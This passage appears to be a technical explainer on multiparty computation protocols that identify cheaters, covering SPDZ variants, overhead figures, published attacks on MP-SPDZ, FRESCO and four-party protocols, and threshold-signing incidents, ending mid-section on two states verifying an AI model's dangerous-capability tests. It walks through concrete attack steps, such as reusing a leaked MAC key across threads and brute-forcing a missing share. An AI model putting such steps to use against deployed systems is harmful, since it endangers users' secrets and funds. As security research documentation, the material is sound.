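The other change is to the shares. In standard SPDZ, the parties need every share to recover a secret. Rivinius and colleagues use Shamir's secret sharing, so any *t* of the *n* servers can recover it. If some servers send false shares, the others ignore those shares and carry on without restarting. However, *t* corrupted servers can also recover everybody's secrets. With nine servers, the choice of *t* has these effects:

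| Servers needed to recover a secret (*t*) | Inputs stay private with up to | The run still finishes with up to | Cheaters named if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 corrupted | 0 corrupted | At least 1 |
| 6 | 5 corrupted | 3 corrupted | At least 4 |
| 5 | 4 corrupted | 4 corrupted | At least 5 |
| 3 | 2 corrupted | 6 corrupted | At least 7 |

An election might use the second row, where three corrupted servers couldn't force a new vote and five couldn't read the ballots. The verdicts hold in every row, even when all nine servers are corrupted.

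The judge names every server that posts something the judge can't verify, even if the run succeeds without that server. This is more than the formal definition requires. Rivinius and colleagues don't think a general definition can express the stronger property, because the trusted party in the ideal model can't see whether a corrupted party followed the protocol.

### One key for all shares, published at the end

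Outsiders can check commitments, but commitments add a lot of overhead. Pairwise tags add much less, though each share needs a tag for every other party and outsiders can't readily use them. *MPC with Publicly Identifiable Abort from Pseudorandomness and Homomorphic Encryption* (Rivinius, 2025) combines the advantages of both by putting a single tag on each share, with one global key for all shares of all parties.

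The tag on Party *i*'s share [*x*]ᵢ is

α · [*x*]ᵢ + PRF(*k*, counter).

As in SPDZ, α is a random key that the parties hold only as shares. A *pseudorandom function* (PRF) takes a secret key *k* and a counter and produces a mask that looks random to anyone without the key. The mask has the same role as *v* in the VOLE tags. But one short key can produce millions of masks, so the parties can later reveal all of them by publishing that key.

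No party knows α or the whole mask, so all of them contribute to each tag. Suppose Party 2's share is 50 and the shares of α are 12, 30 and 5, as before. Each party also computes its own part of the mask:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of α | 12 | 30 | 5 | 47 |
| Part of the mask | 20 | 9 | 44 | 73 |
| Contribution to the tag | 14 | 95 | 92 | 100 |

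Party 1's contribution is 12 × 50 + 20, which is 14 modulo 101, but Party 1 must not learn the 50, so Party 2 encrypts its share with homomorphic encryption. Party 1 multiplies the encrypted share by 12 and adds an encryption of 20, without seeing the share itself. Party 3 does the same with its own numbers. Party 2 decrypts the result and obtains the tag, 100. Party 2 might work out Party 1's 12 from the random noise in the encryptions, so Party 1 adds much more noise to hide it.

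During the online phase, the servers broadcast their shares openly and the tags in encrypted form. Tags on sums and differences follow from the original tags, as with VOLE. After the last opening, the servers publish α and the keys for the masks, which lets anyone check every share.

If Party 2 announced 51 with the tag 100, an outsider computes 47 × 51 + 73, which is 46 modulo 101, and identifies Party 2 as the cheater because the tags don't match. If Party 2 had known α in advance, it could have posted 46 as its tag, so the servers must publish the keys last. They must also have committed to the keys beforehand. Otherwise a corrupted Party 1 could publish 13 instead of 12 and make Party 2's correct tag look false.

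Party 1 could also try to frame Party 2 during preprocessing. If Party 1 contributes 15 instead of 14, Party 2 gets the tag 0, which is wrong for its share. Party 2 then honestly announces 50 with the tag 0, and the tag check fails.

The protocol prevents this by checking preprocessing first. Once Party 1's keys are public, an outsider can repeat Party 1's calculation on Party 2's encrypted share and compare the result with the encrypted message that Party 1 sent. The two don't match, which identifies Party 1 as the cheater. Party 2's share stays encrypted throughout. Rivinius's checks require only three field elements from each party, plus the information that opens the commitments to those elements, regardless of the number of tags.

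Once α is public, anyone can forge tags with it, so the servers can't use it to protect a result they haven't revealed yet. If they revealed the result before publishing α, a cheater could see it before anyone had checked the computation, so the protocol has a second key, ω.

Suppose the result is 20. Preprocessing has supplied a random number, say 60, with tags under both keys. The servers open the difference, 20 − 60, which is 61 modulo 101, with tags under α. They then publish α and check the whole computation, including this 61. They open the 60, with tags under ω, only if everything is correct, and add it to the 61 to get 20 modulo 101. They then publish ω and the matching mask keys, and everyone checks the last step. A party that cheated earlier is exposed before anybody learns the result. A party can still spoil the last step after seeing the others' shares of the 60, but everyone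 can identify that party using the check under ω.

If Party 2 sends a false share at the start of a long computation, the late check doesn't detect it until the end, and the work in between is wasted. Publishing α also makes the unused material unusable after every run, whereas in SPDZ-2 this happens only after a failed run.

The tags also depend on at least one server keeping its key shares secret until the end. If all three servers pool their key shares (12, 30 and 5) and their parts of the mask, they can compute the tag 46 for the false share 51, which will pass the tag check. Commitments with independent parameters don't have this weakness, so for clients who trust none of the servers, the tags alone are weaker evidence than the 2022 protocol offers.

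### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Wang, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference*, try to avoid the trade-off between privacy and finishing the run. They build on the 2022 protocol but add a third party outside the group of servers. If one server accuses another, the third party checks the accusation against the commitments. If the accusation is right, the third party publishes a key that the other servers use to recover the cheater's share and continue the run.

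Inputs stay private as long as one server is honest, and the run can finish with up to *n* − 2 corrupted servers. If *n* − 1 servers cheat, the protocol aborts, because publishing their shares would let the remaining server combine them with its own and read the input.

The gain comes from stronger trust assumptions. Both the third party and the client, which generates the parameters for the commitments and the encryption, must follow the protocol. Wang and colleagues suggest that one of the clients could act as the third party. This works for a customer who rents servers and wants a correct answer, but it is less convincing to an outsider who also suspects the customer.

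In *Multi-Committee MPC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapt the 2025 technique to large groups in which a fixed fraction of the parties, such as one in ten, is honest. They divide the circuit into layers and give each layer to a small committee, so that total communication stays constant as the group grows. They also change when the checks happen and send openings through a king to reduce the number of messages. They state a guarantee of identifiable abort for the participants, but an outsider would also need a public record of the messages to and from the king.

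In *Efficient, UC-secure and Publicly Auditable MPC from OLE & VOLE-in-the-head*, Baum and Zok (2026) aim to prove to third parties that the output is correct, even if all parties are corrupted. They improve on the 2014 protocol that could verify a result but couldn't identify a cheater. In their abstract, they promise a proof of the output but don't mention identifying anyone. If the proof is missing or wrong, an outsider knows not to trust the result, but that alone doesn't show which party is to blame.

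Their commitments use *VOLE-in-the-head*, which makes VOLE tags publicly checkable. In ordinary VOLE, a second party keeps Δ secret. Here, the committing party simulates the exchange by itself and fixes the messages before a hash of them determines Δ. As with the late publication of α, a cheater learns the checking key too late to use it.

### The assumptions behind the verdicts

An outsider's verdict is only as reliable as the assumption that prevents a cheater from forging the evidence, and this assumption differs between protocols.

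| Protocol | What outsiders learn | If all computing parties are corrupted | What prevents forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | All parties that deviated | The verdict holds | Hardness of discrete logarithms |
| Baum and colleagues (2020) | At least one cheater | No guarantee | Secure oblivious transfer, commitments, and a hash function that stays unpredictable on related keys |
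| Rivinius and colleagues (2022) | Every server that posted an invalid message | The verdict holds | Hardness of lattice problems, and a hash function that behaves like a random one |
| Rivinius (2025) | Servers with false tags or false preprocessing messages | The tags can be forged | The pseudorandom function, noise that hides the key, and commitments to the keys |
| Baum and Zok (2026) | Whether the output is correct | The proof holds | A hash function that behaves like a random one |

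A party with a large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and open Pedersen commitments falsely, which is one reason to use lattice-based cryptography. Rivinius and colleagues expected their 2022 protocol to resist quantum computers, perhaps after small changes, but left the detailed analysis for later.

BGV, as Rivinius and colleagues use it, relies on structured lattices, whose regular algebraic form speeds up calculations. Its security therefore depends on attackers being unable to exploit that structure.

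The 2022 protocol uses commitments based on structured lattices as evidence. An attacker who could break them during a run could open a false share and escape blame, or make a wrong result look correct. The 2025 protocol also uses lattice-based encryption, BGV, as its code description in Ecosyste.ms' *pia-mpc* shows, but its tags depend less on it. The added noise already has to hide Party 1's key share from Party 2, which can decrypt the message. Someone who broke the encryption would see no more of the key than Party 2 does, so they still could not forge a tag.

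In both protocols, the permanent bulletin board puts privacy at greater risk than the integrity of the evidence. An attacker can copy the encrypted inputs or shares today and decrypt them whenever an attack becomes practical, but it can't change the evidence from an old run.

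## What identification costs over standard SPDZ

To name a cheater, the parties must store, send or check more data than SPDZ requires, and they do most of this extra work even when everyone is honest. Most published overhead figures are calculated counts of numbers sent, messages or rounds, and only a few are measured running times. Several teams also compare their protocols with a relative of SPDZ instead of SPDZ itself, so the baseline varies.

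### What SPDZ sends for one multiplication

SPDZ parties add secrets without communicating, so nearly all online traffic comes from multiplications. For each multiplication, the parties open ε and δ through one party, called the king. The other *n* − 1 parties each send the king two shares, and the king sends each of them the two sums, for a total of 4(*n* − 1) field elements. With three parties and a 64-bit prime, that is 8 elements or 64 bytes, so a million multiplications take 64 megabytes. The MAC check adds very little traffic because it covers many openings at once.

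A protocol that checks individual shares usually can't save traffic this way, because Party 3 can't check Party 2's share if it sees only the king's total. If each party sends its two shares to every other party, the group sends 2*n*(*n* − 1) elements per multiplication. This is 12 elements instead of 8 with three parties, and 180 instead of 36 with ten.

Pairwise tags also take up more storage. For each triple, an SPDZ party stores six elements: three shares and three tag shares. With pairwise tags, it stores its three shares, a tag on each of them for every other party, and a key for each of the other parties' shares. That makes 6*n* − 3 elements, or 15 with three parties and 57 with ten. Cohen and colleagues put the difference at a factor of about *n*.

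### Counts for honest runs

Spini and Fehr keep the king and the single tag, so their online phase requires almost the same communication and computation as SPDZ's when everyone is honest. Both still grow in proportion to *n* for each multiplication. The block checks require extra broadcasts, but the number of checks depends only on the number of parties. Three parties run three block checks whether the circuit has 300 gates or three million, so the overhead is negligible for a large circuit but may be noticeable for a small one. These figures cover only the online phase.

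The number of online messages in the signature protocol by Orsini and colleagues grows with *n*², as in the older design by Bendlin and others. This improves on the 2014 compiler by Ishai and colleagues, whose online communication is higher by a further factor that depends on the security level.

Most of the overhead is in preprocessing, and honest parties incur it in every run. According to Baum and colleagues, the number of broadcasts it needs per multiplication grows with *n*³ for *n* parties, because the parties have to perform about *n*² verifiable decryptions. Going from three parties to ten therefore multiplies the broadcasts by about 37.

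Cohen and colleagues compare their preprocessing with unmodified MASCOT and with the multiplication protocol they adapted. They calculate that it needs about 50% more data and three more rounds if nobody cheats. In their example with 10 inputs, 10,000 wires and 128-bit security, the data also stays below twice the baseline.

These percentages count only the contents of messages. MASCOT sends its messages over private links, and most of its data concerns just two parties, while the new protocol broadcasts everything. Without a broadcast channel, each party must send every message separately to all the others, so 50% more content becomes about three times MASCOT's traffic with three parties and about 13 times with ten. Ensuring that everyone received the same message would require further communication. The 50% figure is realistic only if broadcasting adds little overhead, for example because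 the parties already share a bulletin board.

### The comparison with Le Mans

Baum and colleagues compare their VOLE protocol with a more recent baseline, the protocol Rachuri and Scholl designed in *Le Mans*. That protocol tolerates a dishonest majority and lets parties join and leave during the computation. It provides security with abort but doesn't identify cheaters. Rachuri and Scholl also helped design the VOLE protocol, so they are comparing it with their own earlier work.

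Le Mans has two versions. In version 1, the parties add tags to the triples during the online phase, and each party sends 12 field elements per multiplication. In version 2, they add the tags during preprocessing, which reduces the number of elements each party sends online to 4 per multiplication.

Baum and colleagues give 12 elements per party in their introduction but 12*n* per party in their appendix. The introduction is almost certainly right, because with a king the group's total traffic grows with *n* while the average per party stays nearly constant. The figure for version 2 fits this reading, since SPDZ's 4(*n* − 1) elements for the group average just under 4 per party.

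In the online phase of the VOLE protocol, each party sends two shares to every other party per multiplication, for a total of 2(*n* − 1) elements. Preprocessing requires as much communication as in version 1 of Le Mans, plus another 2(*n* − 1) elements per party to add tags to the triples and check them.

| Field elements sent per party and multiplication | Formula | 2 parties | 3 parties | 10 parties |
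|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOLE protocol, online only | 2(*n* − 1) | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Le Mans version 2, online only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| VOLE protocol, online and tagging | 4(*n* − 1) | 4 | 8 | 36 |
| Le Mans version 1, online and tagging | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Comparing the VOLE protocol's 2(*n* − 1) elements with the 12 of version 1 makes the VOLE protocol look better than it is, because only the 12 includes tagging. With tagging included on both sides, the VOLE protocol sends less than Le Mans with two or three parties, the same with four, and three times as much with ten. If the triples already have tags, the two protocols send the same amount with three parties, and the VOLE protocol sends 4.5 times as much with ten. By this count, identifying cheaters adds little or no traffic for small groups. The advantage at two parties is partly due to rounding, since 4(*n* − 1) elements shared between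 two parties is 2 each.

Both protocols also need about *n*² pairwise correlations for every multiplication, which the parties produce with VOLE and a related protocol for single values. With recent techniques, two parties can exchange short seeds and expand them locally into long lists of correlated numbers, so the traffic grows only with the logarithm of the circuit size. The computation for every multiplication still grows with *n*², but this is also true of Le Mans, which does not identify cheaters.

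The counts leave out digital signatures, which the VOLE protocol adds to every message. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, as much as eight 64-bit field elements. If the parties perform thousands of multiplications in the same round, one signature can cover all the shares that one party sends to another. In a circuit where each multiplication depends on the previous one, the signature would be four times as large as the two shares it protects.

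### How a cheater can force broadcasts

A cheater can slow the VOLE protocol without causing an abort, either by withholding a message as its sender or by falsely complaining as its recipient that it never arrived. The recipient's complaint forces the sender to broadcast the message, and the other parties can't tell which of the two cheated.

The cheater can repeat this in every round. Baum and colleagues estimate that doing so can double the number of rounds and force all the protocol's messages onto the broadcast channel. The forced broadcasts don't expose new secrets to the attacker, because two honest parties never complain about each other, so the attacker already controlled either the sender or the recipient.

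For the same reason, a single corrupted party can't force everything onto the broadcast channel. Ten parties have 90 one-way links between them, and one corrupted party is at one end of 18 of them. With five corrupted parties, the number rises to 70, and it reaches 90 only when at most one party is honest.

The amount of communication a forced broadcast requires depends on the network. Over private links, the sender must send at least *n* − 1 copies of each message, and the recipients must exchange further messages to agree on what it sent. In the online phase the copies add little, because each party already sends its shares to everyone. In preprocessing, most messages are meant for one recipient, so with ten parties, broadcasting such a message takes at least nine copies instead of one.

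Even in this worst case, the number of broadcasts per multiplication grows with *n*², whereas in the protocol by Orsini and colleagues it grows with *n*³ when everyone is honest. But identifiable abort requires the honest parties to identify a cheater only when the run fails, so an attacker that just wants to delay the result can keep forcing broadcasts, and the honest parties may never agree on who is responsible.

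A cheater can't cause this kind of delay in the protocol by Cohen and colleagues because it already broadcasts everything. Even when every party is honest, that protocol has the overhead that the VOLE protocol has only when a cheater forces it.

### Counts for runs that a cheater spoils

When a run of Cohen and colleagues' protocol fails, the total overhead over the baseline rises from about 50% more data to about 100%, and from three extra rounds to six. The additional data is mainly the values that parties reveal to clear themselves.

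In the VOLE protocol, the parties open their random tapes and recompute the messages. Baum and colleagues consider this fairly efficient because it requires no zero-knowledge proofs. But if triple generation fails, each party has to replay every party's work. With ten parties, each does roughly ten times the computation it did in the original run, although the parties don't have to wait for one another between rounds.

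Spini and Fehr give different figures depending on what the cheater does:

| Outcome | Cost compared with SPDZ's online phase |
|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | About the same |
| Somebody cheats, but the run finishes | At most twice as much |
| The run stops without agreement on the cheater | At most twice as much |
| The run stops and everyone names the same cheater | Additional cryptographic work that grows with the circuit |

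The last case takes the most work because the parties have to check commitments. In a block with a million multiplications, each party opens two million shares, and the others have to combine a similar number of encryptions to check that party's combined share. In standard SPDZ, the number of cryptographic operations in the online phase doesn't depend on the size of the circuit. However, the parties check commitments only once, since the run then ends with them agreeing on who cheated. Spini and Fehr expect this case to be rare because a cheater gains little by slowing the others down and being exposed.

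None of these figures includes the work of restarting after a failed run. Expelling each identified cheater limits the number of failed runs. Standard SPDZ has no such limit because it doesn't identify cheaters, so a protocol that takes twice as long per run can still be faster overall for a group that expects sabotage.

### Timed runs

The 2025 protocol puts one tag on each share and lets outsiders check it. Rivinius timed it against a version of SPDZ written with the same software library. This comparison is fairer than one between programs by different teams, but it doesn't show how the protocol would perform against a heavily optimized framework such as MP-SPDZ.

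According to the code description on Ecosyste.ms, the parties ran in separate containers on a single machine with a 14-core processor and a graphics card, and software imitated the network between them. The "local" network had a delay of 10 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 1 gigabit per second, while the wide-area network had 50 milliseconds and 50 megabits per second. Each result is the average of ten runs. The example configuration has two servers and two clients.

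For online multiplication, the running times differ by a factor of 4.21 on the local network and 2.35 on the wide-area network. Rivinius doesn't specify in the slides which protocol is slower, but it must be the new one. When SPDZ servers open a value, they send only their shares, whereas the new protocol's servers add an encrypted tag to each share and so send about twice as much data. On the wide-area network, where sending data takes most of the time, the ratio of 2.35 is close to that factor of two. On the faster local network, computation makes up more of the total. Real local networks often have delays well below 10 milliseconds, so the ratio there could be even higher.

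The protocol does better at secure aggregation, in which servers add up numbers from many clients and reveal only the total. In Rivinius's example, the clients train a machine learning model together without showing one another their data. The servers only add, so most of the work is getting inputs from the clients and returning results to them.

| Secure aggregation compared with SPDZ | Local network | Wide-area network |
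|---|---|---|
| Online phase | 17% slower | 18% faster |
| Preprocessing | 2.3 times as fast | 2.3 times as fast |

The signs of the first row's figures, −17% and +18% in the slides, again need interpretation. Rivinius's abstract claims an online speedup of up to 18%, so the positive figure is a gain and the negative one a loss. In the preprocessing test, SPDZ handled smaller problems than the new protocol because it ran out of memory on larger ones.

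These gains come from a simpler exchange with outside clients, not from identifying cheaters in itself. In standard SPDZ, an outside client holds no share of the key, so the servers need extra steps to convince it that its input and result are correct. In the new protocol, the client can check the published tags itself. A group of parties that supply their own inputs wouldn't benefit from this change.

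### The cost of checking the evidence

Rivinius also measured how long it takes to check the evidence. The preprocessing check repeats one server's calculation on another server's encrypted share, and the tag check tests an announced share against its tag.

| Machine | Preprocessing check | Tag check | A billion of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1,309 ns | 20.83 ns | 22 minutes |
| 40-core computing node | 211 ns | 1.05 ns | 3.5 minutes |
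| Titan RTX graphics card | 107 ns | 0.44 ns | 1.8 minutes |
| A100 graphics card | 18 ns | 0.19 ns | 19 seconds |

The last column is a simple extrapolation that ignores the time needed to download and store the evidence and assumes equal numbers of the two kinds of check. The servers check one another's calculations in pairs, so each tagged value needs more preprocessing checks as the number of servers grows.

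The preprocessing check takes 18 nanoseconds on the fastest machine and over a microsecond on a laptop, so the abstract's claim that servers verify an operation in "a few nanoseconds" is optimistic. An outsider with ordinary hardware could still check a large computation. The tag check alone is about 60 to 240 times faster, depending on the machine, but an outsider needs both checks to avoid blaming an honest server.

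Rivinius and colleagues benchmarked their 2022 protocol, which uses lattice commitments, against protocols with and without public accountability. Rivinius, who also worked on the 2025 protocol, later described commitment-based methods as requiring a lot of computation, including for verification. He says the 2025 protocol's complexity is similar to that of SPDZ versions that use homomorphic encryption.

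### Why the figures don't form a ranking

Cohen and colleagues calculated 50% extra data in preprocessing, while Rivinius measured a factor of 4.21 in running time in the online phase, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The protocols also provide different guarantees, since Rivinius's servers publish their evidence for clients and other outsiders.

| Protocol | Baseline | Overhead in an honest run | Additional cost under attack | Evidence |
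|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spini and Fehr | SPDZ, online phase | Almost none | Up to twice the baseline, or commitment checks | Count |
| Orsini and colleagues | Design by Bendlin and others | Similar growth online, but *n*³ broadcasts in preprocessing | Forced broadcasts online | Count |
| Baum and colleagues | Le Mans | 4(*n* − 1) elements per party against 12, including tagging | Up to twice the rounds, forced broadcasts, replay after a failure | Count |
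| Cohen and colleagues | MASCOT, preprocessing | 50% more data, 3 more rounds | Total rises to 100% more data and 6 more rounds | Count |
| Rivinius | SPDZ in the same library | Online multiplication 4.21 or 2.35 times as long | Not timed | Timed runs |

Changing the number of parties or the network can reverse a comparison. The VOLE protocol sends less data than Le Mans with three parties but more with ten, while the example configuration for Rivinius's tests has only two servers. The same aggregation protocol is slower than SPDZ on one network and faster on the other.

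Field size also affects the results. A 128-bit element takes twice as much space as a 64-bit one, which a count of field elements doesn't show. In a small field, the parties need several tags per share to make a correct guess unlikely, and a formula that assumes one tag per share leaves out the extra tags.

Some of the comparisons also rest on expectations. Baum and colleagues expect their protocol to be much faster than the one by Orsini and colleagues, but acknowledge that this is hard to estimate without an implementation, and they have not published one. The protocols by Spini and Fehr, Orsini and colleagues, and Cohen and colleagues also appear to have no published implementation of the full computation. The code for Rivinius's 2025 protocol is public, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research gave it a badge for reproduced results.

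## What attacks on working software show

A security proof covers a protocol as written, but programs often depart from it, for example by splitting work among threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) or postponing a check to save time. Kyster and colleagues examined three open-source implementations of SPDZ (MP-SPDZ, SCALE-MAMBA and FRESCO) and found vulnerabilities or other security problems in all three.

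### Two threads, one key

The main attack uses the key that a failed MAC check reveals. It works against MP-SPDZ and SCALE-MAMBA, which let several threads use the same key at once.

Suppose two threads share the key 47 from the earlier example. In the first thread, Party 2 sends 51 instead of 50. All parties commit to their check values, and Parties 1 and 3 open theirs, 91 and 18. Party 2 adds its own check value, 46, and computes the key from the sum, but delays opening its commitment, so the honest parties don't know yet that the check will fail. Party 2 then uses the key in the second thread, where it raises a value by 5 and its check value by 33. That check passes, and the honest parties accept a false number. According to Kyster and colleagues, the attack can sometimes expose private inputs too.

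Deleting the key after a failed check doesn't prevent this, because the second thread can finish before anyone notices the failure. SPDZ's security proof doesn't rule it out either, because it assumes that any protocols running alongside SPDZ are independent, and two threads that share a key are not independent.

*Common Multi-Party Computation Pitfalls*, a guide for programmers, describes the repairs to MP-SPDZ. Threads now coordinate their MAC checks so that one check finishes before another can interfere with it. Programs with several threads also run a check before and after every opening. The order of steps matters in the repair too. At one point, a thread reported completion before verifying the other parties' commitments, and the developers had to move that report to the end. MP-SPDZ's list of security fixes mentions another race condition of this kind, which Tadas Majoravas reported.

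Spini and Fehr's protocol should resist this leak because it masks the sum before anyone sees it, but no software for it has been published, so no one has been able to test that.

### Copied commitments and missing randomness

FRESCO avoids the attack because it runs each session in a single thread, but its commitments had a flaw. A party committed to its check value by hashing the value with a random string, without including its identity. With two parties, a cheater could copy the other's commitment and later its opening, making both check values the same. In fields where any number added to itself gives zero, which are common for computing on bits, the two values then summed to zero and the check passed whatever number the parties had opened. Modulo 101, the trick would fail because 91 + 91 is 81, not zero. FRESCO's developers fixed the flaw in February 2025 by adding the party's number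 to the hash.

Many of the other entries on MP-SPDZ's list are ordinary programming errors with serious effects:

- A missing initialization set every party's share of the MAC key to zero in computations on bits. With a key of zero, the check passes for every false number.
- Every 64th "random" bit was always zero. The developers noticed only when it caused trouble in setting up machine learning models.
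- A malicious party could send data that overflowed the memory reserved for it on another party's machine.
- MP-SPDZ didn't bind parties to one share of the MAC key across threads and runs. Sela Navot found that a cheater could switch keys and possibly learn something about a secret from whether the check failed.

### When catching the cheater reveals the secret

A check can also cause a leak. In *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC*, Brüggemann and Schneider (2026) attacked Trident, Fantastic Four and Quad, three protocols that postpone their checks until just before the output. Each involves four parties and assumes that at most one is corrupted, so it assumes a much weaker adversary than SPDZ does.

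In Fantastic Four, a secret is the sum of four shares, and each party knows all but one of them. Two parties can therefore compute any message that a third needs. One sends the message, and the other later sends a hash of all such messages, which the recipient checks against what it received.

Suppose Party 3 is corrupted and wants to learn another party's input, *d* = 42. It knows three of the shares, 10, 25 and 30, but not the fourth, 78. During one multiplication, it sends Party 2 a number that is too large by 1. Party 2 unknowingly uses this number in the next multiplication, which involves *d*, so its next message to Party 3 is 93 instead of 15, too large by the missing share. Party 4, which never saw the false number, sends a hash of the correct 15. Party 3 subtracts each possible share from 93 and hashes the result until it matches Party 4's hash. Only 78 works, and the four shares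 add up to 143, which is 42 modulo 101.

The run always fails, but by then Party 3 has learned the secret. Trying every share is practical for 32-bit numbers. With much larger numbers, Party 3 can still test whether a guess at the secret is right. Brüggemann and Schneider demonstrated such a test on MP-SPDZ's version of Fantastic Four.

The protocols' security proofs implicitly assumed that the parties check each multiplication before using its result. The papers presented the delayed check as an optimization, and later designers reused it. A fourth protocol, SWIFT, seems to avoid the main attack only because of an unrelated optimization, and an imprecise passage in its specification could allow another attack.

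To fix this, Brüggemann and Schneider combine all the comparisons in one small secure computation that reveals a single bit indicating whether any comparison failed. The computation must not reveal which one failed, because that can depend on a secret. But parties need this kind of information to identify a cheater.

One version of Fantastic Four tries to assign blame. If a number and its hash don't match, it assumes that one of the two senders or the recipient cheated and that the remaining party is therefore honest. The others may then give that party their shares so that it can finish the computation. This reasoning fails when checks are delayed. In the example, parties 2 and 4 contradict each other although both are honest. Brüggemann and Schneider also found cases in which both senders and the recipient are honest, so the party that the protocol trusts with everyone's secrets is the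 cheater.

They suggest running the fast joint check first and, if it fails, going through the computation layer by layer to find the first mismatch, which only the cheater can have caused. This would double the number of rounds when somebody cheats. They leave the security proof to future work.

The attack doesn't carry over directly to SPDZ, where only one party holds each share. But any protocol that assigns blame has to allow for an honest party that computed correctly from a false number. Spini and Fehr handle this by comparing the king's totals before opening any commitments, and Baum and colleagues by replaying each party's work from the messages it received. A programmer who postponed or reordered those steps for speed could lose both privacy and the ability to identify the cheater correctly.

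### What current frameworks report after a failure

As of late 2026, no general SPDZ framework appears to offer identifiable abort. Veldhuizen and colleagues describe SPDZ, the basis of MP-SPDZ and SCALE-MAMBA, as providing only security with abort. Rivinius's public code is a research prototype for one protocol.

The demonstration code for *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* shows what honest users of MP-SPDZ see. The demonstration has four parties, numbered 0 to 3, and Party 2 is the cheater.

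| Party | Error message, in substance |
|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | Another party reset the connection |
| 1 (honest) | Hash mismatch involving Parties 2 and 3 |
| 2 (cheater) | Hash mismatch involving Parties 1 and 3 |
| 3 (honest) | The connection broke |

Party 1 has narrowed the suspects to two, one of whom is honest. Parties 0 and 3 know only that they lost contact, and in the cheater's log, the suspects are two honest parties. This is normal for MP-SPDZ, which simply ends the process when a check fails.

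MP-SPDZ's developers intend it for comparing the performance of protocols and advise against using it for critical work. Kyster and colleagues likewise conclude that no open-source MPC code is ready for production. However, when Brüggemann and Schneider reported their attack to the maintainers of three affected programs in January 2026, all three added repairs or warnings before the details became public in March.

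### Threshold signing

The nearest practical use of identifiable abort is *threshold signing*. Several parties hold shares of a signing key, and a large enough group of them can sign a message without anyone seeing the whole key. Cryptocurrency services use this to protect funds, usually with ECDSA, a common type of signature.

A signing group needs to identify cheaters because one member can otherwise block every payment. Cohen and colleagues argue that a small, closed group can investigate such sabotage by other means, but a blockchain network that anyone can join can't. They added their committed multiplications to a three-round signing protocol by Doerner and others. In the resulting protocol, when a party cheats during signing, the attempt fails and everyone learns who did it, but the key remains usable. If each failure made the key unusable, a single cheater could lock everyone out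 of their funds.

Cohen and colleagues describe the added communication and computation as modest, well within the range of signing protocols that companies already use without identification. This suggests that the protocol is practical, but they don't report any deployment.

The company io.finnet built a signing library on another protocol with identifiable aborts, by Canetti and others, and hired auditors to review it. Their findings appear in Kudelski Security's *Multiple CVEs in threshold cryptography implementations* (2023). Four of the flaws were serious enough for io.finnet to publish them as a warning to other projects. One let a cheater replay an honest party's zero-knowledge proof as its own, because the proof wasn't tied to a particular session, and so pass the check that should have exposed it.

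Software can also identify a cheater but fail to report who it was. *Common Multi-Party Computation Pitfalls* describes signing programs that crash or return a generic error when a check fails, and gives Silence Laboratories' dkls23 library as an example. The application can then either destroy the key, which lets any cheater destroy keys at will, or try again with the same parties, which may let the cheater learn a little more of a secret each time.

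An attack on the cryptocurrency network THORChain in May 2026 shows how dangerous repeated failures can be. The attacker joined as an ordinary node, planted a malformed encryption key during setup, and then made signing fail 864 times in two and a half days. Each failure leaked a fragment of the other nodes' key shares, until the attacker could sign alone. The attacker took about $10.7 million from one of five vaults, according to THORChain (2026).

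THORChain imposed small penalties for the failures, which shows that it could link them to a node. But nodes often fail for innocent reasons, and nobody was counting this node's failures. THORChain now plans to monitor failures per node and to replace its signing protocol, possibly with one from the same family as Doerner's. Identifying the party behind a failed run therefore helps only if somebody acts on that information, and it is not safe to let that party try again unless failures reveal nothing.

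Identifiable abort doesn't help if the attack never causes a failure. Verichains found flaws in several signing libraries that let one malicious party extract the whole key after one or two signatures while appearing innocent to the others.

### What an audit can establish

A successful attack proves that a particular version of a program was insecure, whatever theorem its developers relied on, while an audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the program is secure. THORChain's code had been audited many times, and in late 2025 its team rechecked it against two known attacks and concluded that neither applied. A thief still stole from it by combining three weaknesses that reviewers had considered minor. The original library's developers had already fixed all three, but THORChain was using an older copy.

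Kyster and colleagues published their audit in 2025, and the following year Brüggemann and Schneider broke a different MP-SPDZ protocol. Neither team tried to certify the rest of the code. Three audited SPDZ programs are too few to estimate how common such flaws are.

Protocols that identify cheaters are at a further disadvantage because they need additional code for signatures, commitments and replaying messages. Much of that code runs only after a failure, so everyday use hardly tests it. The lack of known attacks on most of these protocols is weak evidence that they are safe, since almost no software implements them.

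### When a fault looks like cheating

The proofs count a bug as corruption, and ordinary mistakes can produce the same symptoms as sabotage. rot256's *Common Multi-Party Computation Pitfalls*, an earlier version of the guide, describes two honest parties that start an oblivious transfer with different session numbers. Their consistency check fails, and each may conclude that the other is malicious.

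A flaw can also let an attacker direct the blame at a chosen victim. Axelar's signing program tofnd once accepted the sender number in a message without checking it against the connection the message came from. Alice could send a bad message in Bob's name, and the others would hold Bob responsible. Signed messages prevent this if the program checks the signatures.

Replaying a party's work from its random tape doesn't reliably distinguish bugs from sabotage. If all parties run software with the same bug, the replay reproduces it and detects nothing wrong. If only one party has installed a patch that changes its messages, the replay may identify that party as the cheater even though its software is correct. The parties therefore have to agree before the run on the exact version of the program that counts as honest.

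## What a failed run proves when only two states take part

Spini and Fehr point out that when a run between two parties fails, the honest one already knows who cheated. Identifiable abort adds nothing here, because there is no second honest party who has to agree on the cheater's identity.

When only two states take part, the difficulty is convincing everyone else which one caused a failed run. Suppose State A has built a powerful AI model and keeps its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) secret. State B has a secret set of tests for dangerous abilities. They use SPDZ to run the tests on the model and learn only how many it failed. If the run breaks down, allies, a treaty body and the public hear each state blame the other.

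Suppose the model failed 20 tests. States A and B hold this result as the shares 70 and 51, which sum to 121, or 20 modulo 101. A sends 71 instead of 70, so B computes 21 and the MAC check fails. B announces that A sent a false share. A replies that it sent 70 and that B made the check fail. Like Party 3 in the earlier dispute over a tag, outsiders can tell that something is wrong but not who is lying.

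### Wrong messages and false accusations

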